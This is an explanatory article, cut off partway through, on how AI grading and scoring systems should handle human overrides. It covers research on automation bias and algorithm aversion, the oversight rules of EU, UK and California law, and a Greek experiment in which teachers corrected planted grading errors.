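# How AI grading and admissions systems should respond when a human overrides them

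## What it means to override an automated score

Schools, universities, lenders and welfare offices use software to score people. The software turns an exam answer, an application essay, a loan request or a benefit claim into a number or a recommendation, sometimes with a simple points formula and sometimes with a large language model. Usually a person then reviews the result and can replace it. An override is a human reviewer's final decision that differs from the system's score or recommendation.

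Institutions often present this human check as the main protection for the people they score. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), for example, tested Anthropic's coding agent as a marker of handwritten university exams. Machine and human totals correlated closely, at 0.97, but the machine gave 0.68 marks more on average, which can decide the result for a student on a grade boundary. As a safeguard, the trial required human review of every grade before it entered the official record. How much protection this gives depends on what the reviewer does with the machine's score and on what the software does when the reviewer changes it.

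### One essay, three responses

In a hypothetical case, a university uses a program to score application essays from 1 to 6. One applicant writes about the year he spent caring for his grandfather, presenting it as a series of pharmacy receipts with a line or two under each. The program gives the essay a 2, mostly for weak organisation. A reviewer thinks the form is deliberate and works well, so she changes the score to 5. She may be right. But the rubric may ask for a sustained argument, and her colleagues may have marked such essays down all month, in which case her 5 could be unfair to the other applicants.

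The software can now defer, which means it accepts the override and does nothing more. The human's 5 goes into the file, and the software's 2 has no further effect.

The program can contest the override by showing the reviewer the rubric's line on organisation and the grounds for its score of 2. Her score of 5 then does not stand until she has reconsidered, typed in a reason or obtained a supervisor's approval.

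The system can instead flag the override by reporting the disagreement to someone other than the reviewer. It sends the essay and both scores to a second reader, or to an auditor who checks a month of such cases at once. The reviewer does no extra work and may never learn of the flag.

In practice, these responses are harder to tell apart. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, calls for every override to be recorded and open to analysis. If nobody opens the log, the system is still deferring to the human. It is flagging its disagreements once an auditor receives them. The checklist also calls for an escalation route, with a documented tie-breaker, for cases where a human and a high-confidence system disagree. This is a form of flagging in which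 the recipient has the power to decide.

Reviewers can also report overrides themselves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives an applicant-assessment example in which the front-line reviewer may ignore the AI evaluation, assess the applicant independently and report this to the other layers of oversight. The weakness is that this report depends on the person whose judgement is in question, whereas a flag, as the word is used here, comes from the system.

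### How reviewers go wrong

Reviewers sometimes change scores that were right, so it isn't obvious that a system should always defer to them. CNIL's *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French data protection authority, warns that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse, because some people accept its suggestions blindly and others reject them on principle.

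Blind acceptance, or automation bias, is the better known of the two. It means accepting a machine's output when the evidence at hand shows it is wrong. On the essay, the reviewer would notice that the receipts tell a well-ordered story and leave the 2 in place anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, is a good starting point for the current evidence. It defines the bias in nearly the same way, as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Older studies found the bias among people using systems without AI, in aviation and in monitoring tasks. Bengio and colleagues report it for AI-assisted decisions as well, including medical diagnosis, and write that evidence from generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. They add that its size appears to vary with the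 task, the interface and how far people must answer for their decisions.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, which made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect, but attitude mattered a good deal, with people sceptical of AI catching more errors than people who favoured automation. A contest screen also adds work to overriding a score and none to accepting it, so it would probably discourage some good overrides along with the bad ones.

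Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's output when following it would have been better. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), whose main experiments concern admissions. Participants played MBA admissions officers and used eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores and essay quality, to forecast how well that person had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Some participants first went through 15 applicants with feedback, and then everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten.

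The model was clearly more accurate: its forecasts correlated with the real outcomes at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the humans. Yet people who had seen it work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it. Across all five studies, two of which used airline traffic instead of applicants, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. However, Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people would abandon a tool altogether, which is a more drastic step than changing one applicant's score.

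Evidence is mixed on whether people more often reject correct automated advice or accept incorrect advice, an error known as automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment with samples from the US Military Academy and the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and the rates of automation bias were just 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online gig workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did something close to their real job, automation bias was much weaker or absent. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises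 literature suggesting that experts also tend to show more algorithm aversion than other people.

This might suggest that an experienced admissions reader is more likely to make a good score worse than to accept a bad one, but I would not rely on that guess much.

Reviewers in workplaces feel a pressure to accept automated scores that participants in laboratory studies don't. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that a reviewer may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right. A reviewer who accepts a wrong score can put part of the blame on the system.

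Anchoring is subtler than either error. People who have already seen a number tend to make judgements closer to it, whoever supplied it. Suppose the reviewer would have given the receipts essay a 5 if she had read it without seeing a score. She sees the machine's 2 first and gives the essay a 4. Any log would record an override, which would look like independent judgement, but seeing the machine's score still lowered the applicant's score by a point.

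*Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, a study from the exams group Cambridge Assessment, notes that even when no machine is involved, examiners marking a script for the second time agree more with the first marker when they can see the first marks. The first marks may have influenced them, or the first examiner's annotations may have helped them find the best mark, and agreement alone cannot show which.

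Rubber-stamping means approving machine outputs without a review that could have changed them. A reviewer who rubber-stamps may never open the essay, whereas one with automation bias at least has the contrary evidence in front of her. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which a decision still counts as solely automated if the human has no "actual influence on the result". A long run of approvals does not prove rubber-stamping, because the reviewer may have read every essay closely and found nothing to change.

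### Who sees the score first

Much of what an override means depends on when the reviewer sees the machine's score. In AI-first review, she sees it before recording her own judgement. In human-first review, she records a provisional score, then sees the machine's and may revise her own. In independent parallel review, she and the machine score the essay separately, she gives her final score without seeing the machine's, and a rule or another person settles any difference.

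Researchers have most often compared the first two orders. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews their work and finds more reports of anchoring under AI-first review, and less reliance on wrong recommendations under human-first review. Human-first review does not necessarily lead to better final answers, and one of the reviewed studies found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders. A plausible reason is that a reader who has already given a 5 will also resist a correct machine score of 2.

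Human-first review also records what the person thought before seeing the AI's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes a way to measure automation bias by counting the cases in which a person abandons an initially correct judgement for a wrong machine output. This count is impossible under AI-first review because the reviewer makes no judgement before seeing the output.

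Exam boards worked on parallel review before AI was involved. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* compared four ways of re-marking disputed scripts, with 32 examiners and exam units from three boards. In the simplest, an examiner reviewed the original marking, which is the human equivalent of AI-first review. In the most elaborate, two examiners marked the script independently without seeing the original marks, and made a joint decision where they differed. Replacing one of them with a program gives independent parallel review, except that the program cannot discuss the mark with the other examiner. Disagreements therefore have to be sent to a person, which makes flagging more or less part of the design.

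Another of the four procedures added a tolerance. If the second mark was within, say, three points of the first, the first stood, so that one legitimate mark would not replace another. This matters for essays because a 4 and a 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 may both be defensible, in which case overriding one with the other neither fixes an error nor introduces one.

### Four outcomes, and two offices with the same override rate

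Where a score is clearly right or wrong, a reviewed case can end in one of four ways.

| | Human accepts | Human overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | The right score stands | The override spoils a right score |
| **Machine wrong** | The error gets through | Corrective override, if the new score is right |

Beck and colleagues call the error in the top right overcorrection and the one in the bottom left undercorrection. Algorithm aversion leads to overcorrection, while automation bias and rubber-stamping lead to undercorrection. The table records only outcomes, though, and a reviewer can also miss an error because nothing in the file revealed it. The table also leaves out cases in which the reviewer replaces one wrong score with another.

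The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the human departs from the system. It is easy to compute and looks like a measure of vigilance. Two offices might use the same tool on 1,000 applications each. The tool is wrong on 100 of them, and each office overrides 50. For simplicity, this example assumes that overriding a wrong score always corrects it and overriding a right score always makes it wrong.

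Office A's reviewers are very good, and all 50 of their overrides hit wrong scores. That leaves 50 errors.

Office B's reviewers override at random. Since one score in ten is wrong, about 5 of their 50 overrides correct wrong scores, and the other 45 replace correct scores with wrong ones. The office ends up with 100 − 5 + 45 = 140 errors, 40 more than if its reviewers had overridden nothing.

| | Office A | Office B |
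|---|---|---|
| Right scores accepted | 900 | 855 |
| Right scores spoiled | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong scores accepted | 50 | 95 |
| Wrong scores corrected | 50 | 5 |
| Errors after review | 50 | 140 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |

Under these assumptions, review helps only if more than half of the overrides are corrective. An office that corrects 25 scores and spoils 25 still has the 100 errors it started with. A third office that accepted every score would also finish with 100 errors, fewer than Office B. From the log alone, managers can tell only that A and B each accepted 950 scores and changed 50. To fill in the rest of the table, somebody has to find out which scores were wrong.

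Office B has a real counterpart in the bail courts of a large American city. Judges there see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant before trial, and they often override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges. They compared how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again with how many would have done so if the algorithm had released the same share of people. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but cases reached the judges more or less at random, so the economists could estimate the missing outcomes from the records of judges who released nearly everyone.

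Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that 69% did worse than a rule that released people at random. The second figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The study found no significant relationship between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they performed. Both groups also used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, so the difference seems to lie in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

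A defendant's later conduct is a firmer standard for judging a bail decision than a rubric is for judging an essay mark. Still, the study shows that reviewers who override equally often can differ greatly in whether their overrides help. A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. It may come from alert reviewers, from reviewers averse to the tool, or from a tool so poor that the EDPS checklist would have advised against using it. The checklist suggests tracking the error detection rate alongside override frequency, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with reviews of individual cases.

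## What the law asks of a human reviewer

Under data protection law in the EU and the UK, and under new rules in California, a genuine human decision takes a case partly or wholly outside the rules on automated decisions. An institution can therefore reduce its legal obligations by adding a human reviewer. This is mostly not true under the EU's AI Act, which classes a system that scores people for education, credit or benefits as high-risk whether or not anyone reviews its output, and requires human oversight as an extra duty.

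### Which scoring systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. In education, they include deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes and detecting cheating in tests. In public benefits, they include assessing a person's eligibility and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming the benefit. In lending, they cover credit scoring and other assessments of a person's creditworthiness, except when the AI is used to detect financial fraud.

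A tool can be high-risk even if it only makes suggestions. The European Commission's examples for *Education and vocational training* include software that proposes grades for work counting towards a final result. Its examples for *Essential Services* include a system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should get unemployment benefit. They also include one that only flags benefit claims for a fraud check, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment.

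According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a provider (the company that develops the system) cannot avoid a system's high-risk classification "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A narrow exemption covers tools that do a minor procedural or preparatory task, polish work a human has already finished, or look for unusual patterns in past human decisions. Scoring or ranking applicants goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and a system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

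The exemption for spotting patterns could cover a tool that flags marks for review. One of the Commission's examples is software that detects when a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern and sends them to another person to investigate. A university that marks by hand could use such a checker without taking on the high-risk duties. If the checker is part of a system that also proposes the marks, the draft guidelines treat both as one system, and the exemption does not apply.

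These guidelines are a draft and would not bind a court even in final form. The Act also covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system, which includes that the system infers from its input how to produce an output. A points formula that officials wrote by hand may fall outside the Act, even if it affects decisions as much as a language model would.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

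Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation".

Most of Article 14 applies to the provider, who builds the oversight measures into the product or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a university, bank or welfare office. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case.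 A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

For the receipts essay, the software company must make it possible to replace the 2 with a 5, and the university must choose a reader who is competent and allowed to do so. Neither article requires anyone to count overrides, check whether they were right or find out how many wrong scores the readers accepted. A university could satisfy the rule on keeping logs by storing them for six months without ever opening them.

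The articles also don't settle how the software should respond to the reader's 5. It may defer, and it is probably also allowed to flag the change to an auditor, since that leaves the new score in place. Whether it may contest the change is less clear. Asking for a reason leaves the reader's power to override intact, but requiring a supervisor to approve every change moves that power to the supervisor. The university would then have trouble showing that the reader had the authority Article 26 requires, unless it had assigned oversight to both of them jointly.

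Article 14 of the Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. It generally bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act has no such rule for exam marks, loans or benefits.

### The duties start in December 2027

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet to the systems in Annex III. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The regulation cites delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

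A system already on the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a private college could keep using an old essay scorer for years without having to comply. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

The omnibus also softened the AI literacy duty, which already applies. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave Brussels more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she is unlikely to want stricter review duties.

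### When a score is already the decision

Until then, the main EU rule on human review is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and challenge the result.

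Because of the word "solely", a bank can argue that a human made the decision if its computer produces a score and an employee then refuses the loan. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this argument in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who was refused a loan asked the agency how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that the lenders made the decisions.

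The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a score that only SCHUFA could explain.

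Institutions cannot rely on merely having a person at the end of the process. If a company sold essay scores to universities, and they rejected nearly everyone who scored below 3, an applicant could use the reasoning from a ruling about credit agencies against the company, though a court might not accept that extension. The ruling does not give a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong.

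SCHUFA makes override rates useful as evidence. A claimant would want to know if the rate was as low as in Poland's job centres, where clerks almost never changed the computer's result. A low rate would not decide a case on its own. Article 22 doesn't require anyone to measure override rates, and an institution that does may be producing evidence against itself.

### How much involvement is enough

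In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This test comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that took effect in February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can make regulations about particular kinds of case.

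Whether human involvement is meaningful now matters less in the UK than under the EU rule. Unless they use sensitive data such as health records, UK organisations may generally make significant decisions by machine alone, provided that they inform people and let them obtain human intervention and challenge the result. Organisations with meaningful human involvement do not have those duties.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, adds some detail in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, written under the earlier law. The ICO says reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it against all the available information rather than apply it routinely. It also advises organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree and cannot show that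 they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO has also suggested slipping in misleading data that a reviewer should reject, which is the idea behind seeded cases. The guidance is not binding, but it comes closer than the legislation to requiring proof of genuine review.

California's privacy regulator has written one of the clearest definitions. Its rules on automated decision-making apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, and businesses already using it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. These decisions include lending and admission to academic programmes. A business avoids the rules if a human decision-maker meets three conditions:

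- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second condition would exclude a reviewer who never opens the essay, but not one who reads every essay and still defers to the AI each time. The rules also apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, which leaves out public universities and most non-profit ones.

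| Rule | What human review changes | Must anyone measure the review? | How must the system respond to an override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Nothing in the classification; it is an added duty | No | It must allow the override |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A real human decision falls outside the article | No | No rule |
| UK data protection law | Meaningful involvement removes the special safeguards | Not by statute; the ICO advises it | No rule |
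| California's rules | Involvement that meets the conditions removes the duties | No | No rule, but the human must be able to change the decision |

### AI marking and academic judgement

Universities in England and Wales have another reason to care whether a human really made the decision. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints, cannot consider any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. A student can complain that the university lost a page of an exam script, but not that a mark of 58 should have been 65.

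Jim Dickinson, in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), argues that AI marking could weaken the protection for academic judgement. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a decision does not qualify merely because an academic made it. Dickinson infers that the protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. Students can't challenge that view, but they can dispute whether anyone formed one, because "who, or what, decided this mark?" is a question of fact, which the OIA can examine.

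Universities usually answer that the software makes a first pass and an academic signs it off. Dickinson replies with a January 2026 working paper from Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which warns that reviewers may anchor on AI marks or check them uncritically. The paper also finds "no efficiency gain" if a human properly reviews every response. A university that saves a lot of marking time may therefore find it harder to show that its academics did the judging.

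No ruling yet confirms that AI-first marking loses the protection. In the closest case Dickinson describes, an MBA student alleged that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The OIA found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than an AI-detection tool's result. That suggests a marker's account can carry considerable weight, at least where the university denies that AI was involved. Once a university officially uses AI in marking, the marker will have to explain what they added.

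An academic who changed a 58 to a 65 clearly formed their own view, so an override is good evidence of human judgment. That judgment is harder to show when the academic accepts the AI's mark. Having academics mark before seeing the AI's mark, or in parallel with it, would help because either leaves a record of their own mark.

### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required that officials be free to override the algorithm, and others required human input to be "meaningful". He argues that all of them depend on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence suggests they do this badly.

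Green's larger objection is that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a tool that should not be used. An agency can answer doubts about an unreliable or unfair algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. If the tool then harms someone, the official takes the blame, while the agency that bought it and the company that built it escape scrutiny. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a proprietary risk score in sentencing, with written warnings about its limits, partly because the score would not determine the sentence and judges could disagree with it.

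Green would put the burden on the institution rather than remove the human reviewer. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that human oversight does not excuse a poor system under the Act. High-risk systems must also meet requirements such as those on data quality and accuracy, and Article 14's oversight rules are aimed particularly at risks that remain after those requirements are applied. Adding a reviewer cannot change a system's classification, so a company gains much less by doing so than it would under California's rules.

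This reply is fairly convincing for systems that clearly count as high-risk, but less so for the exemptions. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler deciding on healthcare benefits. The tool is exempt from the high-risk duties partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. But a busy case handler may well read only the summary, and the tool would then be exempt partly because of a review that didn't happen.

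There is also a practical case for keeping reviewers whose average record is poor, because a reviewer can respond to facts the system never received, and the best bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study beat the algorithm. Green could accept this and still ask the agency to show that its own reviewers are among the good ones.

The AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the Act should instead regulate the risk of the bias directly, and they doubt that the awareness duty can be enforced easily. An inspector can check that a training slide mentions the bias, but a tired reader who remembers the slide may still accept a wrong score.

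The duty may also fall on the wrong party. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. A software company can warn about over-reliance, but the university decides how much time a reader gets for each essay. Article 26 requires the university to give its reviewers training and support, but doesn't mention automation bias.

Article 14 can be read as treating awareness as only a means. It begins by requiring that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could take that word to demand evidence of results. A fixed target would also be hard to write. Nobody could fairly require reviewers to catch 90% of wrong essay scores without first settling which scores are wrong, and providers do not control the conditions in which reviewers work. These are good reasons not to put a single number in the statute, but they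 do not explain why deployers need not test their reviewers at all.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards draw on research into automation bias and how people work with AI. Companies that follow an officially published standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so this could have a real effect on products. But only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated that month. The rest were still in development.

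## Greek teachers checking planted grading errors

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a planted-error test, much like the one the ICO suggests, on 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise from their own field, such as mathematics or ancient Greek, with a first mark of 5 out of 10. About half read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an algorithmic grading system had. The researchers had chosen the mark themselves, so the two groups differed only in the source they were shown.

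The mark of 5 was always wrong. Each exercise had five parts, and a list beside it showed which were correct. Some teachers saw four correct parts, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw only one correct part, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

### The grading fairness gap

Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher ended up from the fair mark. They call this distance the grading fairness gap:

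gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, whether the correct grade was 8 or 2. A teacher who fully corrected the error had a gap of 0. Raising the 5 to a 6 when the correct grade was 8 counted as an override but still left a gap of 2.

The measure ignores direction, so a teacher who overcorrected and gave the harshly marked work a 10 also had a gap of 2. This doesn't seem to have affected the results much, since they held when the researchers left out marks beyond the fair one.

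| Planted error | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

If every teacher had either left the 5 or replaced it with the fair mark, the averages would mean that 46 in 100 teachers left a harsh mark unchanged when it came from a colleague, and 53 in 100 when it came from the algorithm. For lenient marks, the figures would be 64 for a colleague and 60 for the algorithm. These are not actual counts, because teachers also chose marks in between.

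### Errors survived under both labels

The larger of the two findings is that teachers left roughly half of the planted error in place, whether or not an AI had supposedly made it. They did so even though they could easily work out the fair mark from the list of correct parts.

A first examiner's annotations may influence a second examiner in the same way. According to *An investigation of targeted double marking for GCSE and GCE*, a study of British school exams, this could make double marking less effective.

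However, the Greek experiment can't show how much of the gap came from seeing the 5, because no group marked the work without seeing an initial mark. Some teachers may have thought the five parts deserved unequal weight, and others may have been lenient. In comments at the end of the survey, teachers wrote that they allow for illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances, and one asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. A teacher who thinks this way might knowingly give a 4 to work worth a 2, which would count towards the gap as an error the teacher had failed to correct.

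Goulas and colleagues found that moving the fair mark up or down by one did not change the effect of the AI label. But this check covers only the difference between the labels, so it doesn't show how large the gaps would have been if nobody had seen a 5.

### The AI label made harsh marks stickier

The second finding, which made the news, was that when the 5 was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they thought an algorithm had given it than if they thought a colleague had. After adjusting for differences in the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties, the difference was 0.300 of a mark, or 22% of the average gap from the fair mark when the 5 was attributed to a colleague. Without adjustment, the difference was 0.200, or 14%.

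Either figure is small compared with the 1.384 marks that teachers left uncorrected when they thought a colleague was responsible. The extra error could still matter if a whole school system used AI marking, because it always goes against the student.

The title of Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore too broad. The AI label had a detectable effect only on harsh marks, and most of the uncorrected error was present even without the label.

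For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" under both labels, but the interval is too wide to show that. It runs from −0.627 to 0.412, so the effect could be as large as the one for harsh marks, or about twice as large in the other direction.

The paper's claim that the label matters more for harsh marks than for lenient ones depends on a separate model that combines both scenarios and finds a statistically significant difference between the two effects. The two intervals in the table would not establish that difference by themselves, so it is less certain than the result for harsh marks.

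### Which teachers deferred, and why

The estimated effect of the AI label varied among teachers. For harsh marks, it was 0.463 among teachers under 51, 0.442 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.533 among humanities teachers and 0.486 among those who rated their own technological literacy highly. It was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower.

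Megalokonomou, in an interview for Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, called the pattern striking because one would expect these teachers to be the most critical users of AI. The paper itself is more cautious, noting that the intervals for some groups overlap, including those for younger and older teachers. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the groups don't differ, and a study that divides its sample in many ways is likely to find a few such contrasts by chance. A school would be unwise to choose its reviewers by age on this evidence.

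Goulas and colleagues also tried to explain the label's effect with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. After entering their mark, teachers rated the original grader from −5 to +5 on ability, good intent, fairness, responsibility and how understandable its reasoning was. For harsh marks, the estimated effect through perceived ability was 0.218, or about 73% of the total, and the effect through responsibility was 0.143, or about 47%. These percentages add up to 120%, so the two effects must overlap.

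The researchers suggest that teachers see a strict algorithm's harshness as a sign of competence, and so leave its mark alone. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive. The experiment randomised the label, not the teachers' opinions of the grader. A teacher who trusts authority in general might both rate the grader highly and leave the mark unchanged, without one causing the other. Teachers also gave their ratings after the marking, so a teacher who had just accepted the 5 may have rated the grader highly to justify that decision.

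The average ratings make it even harder to accept that teachers deferred more to the algorithm because of its perceived competence. In both scenarios, teachers rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. Megalokonomou told Dolan that teachers also considered the AI less fair and less accountable, and that most did not want to use it.

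For lenient marks, all five routes were statistically significant and pointed towards fairer marks under the AI label, but the experiment found no overall effect of the label for these routes to explain.

### What one exercise per teacher leaves out

The registered plan for the experiment differs somewhat from the published version. Researchers register a plan before collecting data so that they can't later pick whichever analysis worked. The public entry, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, describes 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. The main outcome is how close the teacher's mark comes to the first grader's. The entry doesn't mention the split between harsh and lenient errors or the fairness gap, but part of it is not public.

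This probably matters little for the harsh result. Between 5 and 8, a mark closer to the first grader's 5 is necessarily further from the fair 8. The p-value of 0.003 would also remain significant after correcting for the two scenarios tested.

The design has more serious limits. Each teacher completed only one exercise, so we can't distinguish teachers who always defer from those who were careless once. The survey took a median of about seven minutes, and no real student received the mark. Teachers grading many real scripts would face fatigue and time pressure, but they would also be responsible for the outcome. Goulas and colleagues accept that such conditions could lead teachers to rely more on either the algorithm or their own judgement.

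Every first mark was also wrong, so the experiment measured only whether teachers corrected errors, not how often they would change a correct mark to a wrong one. A teacher who distrusted algorithms enough to re-mark everything from scratch would have done well here, but might have done equally well or much worse if most of the first marks had been correct.

The same team has registered a trial that would fill some of these gaps, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025). Teachers mark several exercises with no AI suggestion, with a suggested mark, or with a suggested mark and a one-sentence reason. Some of the suggestions are wrong. The team hopes to recruit 1,500 teachers, but the registration gives no results.

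All the Greek teachers saw the first mark before giving their own, so the results apply to reviews in which the human sees the AI's mark first. The order may matter a good deal. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which trainee teachers in China who recorded their own judgement first had nearly twice the odds of answering correctly when the AI's advice was wrong. Reviewers in a Ghanaian fellowship competition, who saw the AI's grade second, often overrode it.

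Finally, the teachers had a list of the right answers. A marker reading an essay has no such list, and may rely more on any available number. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese-language course paper with a made-up AI-detection report. Teachers who were told the detection rate was 87% gave the paper lower marks than those who were told it was 7%.

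Some of that may be reasonable, because a machine-written paper shows less of the student's own thinking. But the 87% group also marked down the paper's logical structure, even though the text was identical. The study used only one text and tested the effect of a suspicion of cheating, not a suggested mark, so it supports the Greek finding only indirectly.

### Teaching assistants who kept most of the AI's ratings

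Most institutions have only a log of what their reviewers did, with no planted errors to check it against. A trial at the University of Michigan produced an unusually detailed log. For *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) gave 11 teaching assistants a tool called FeedbackWriter to help them comment on essays in an economics course with 354 students.

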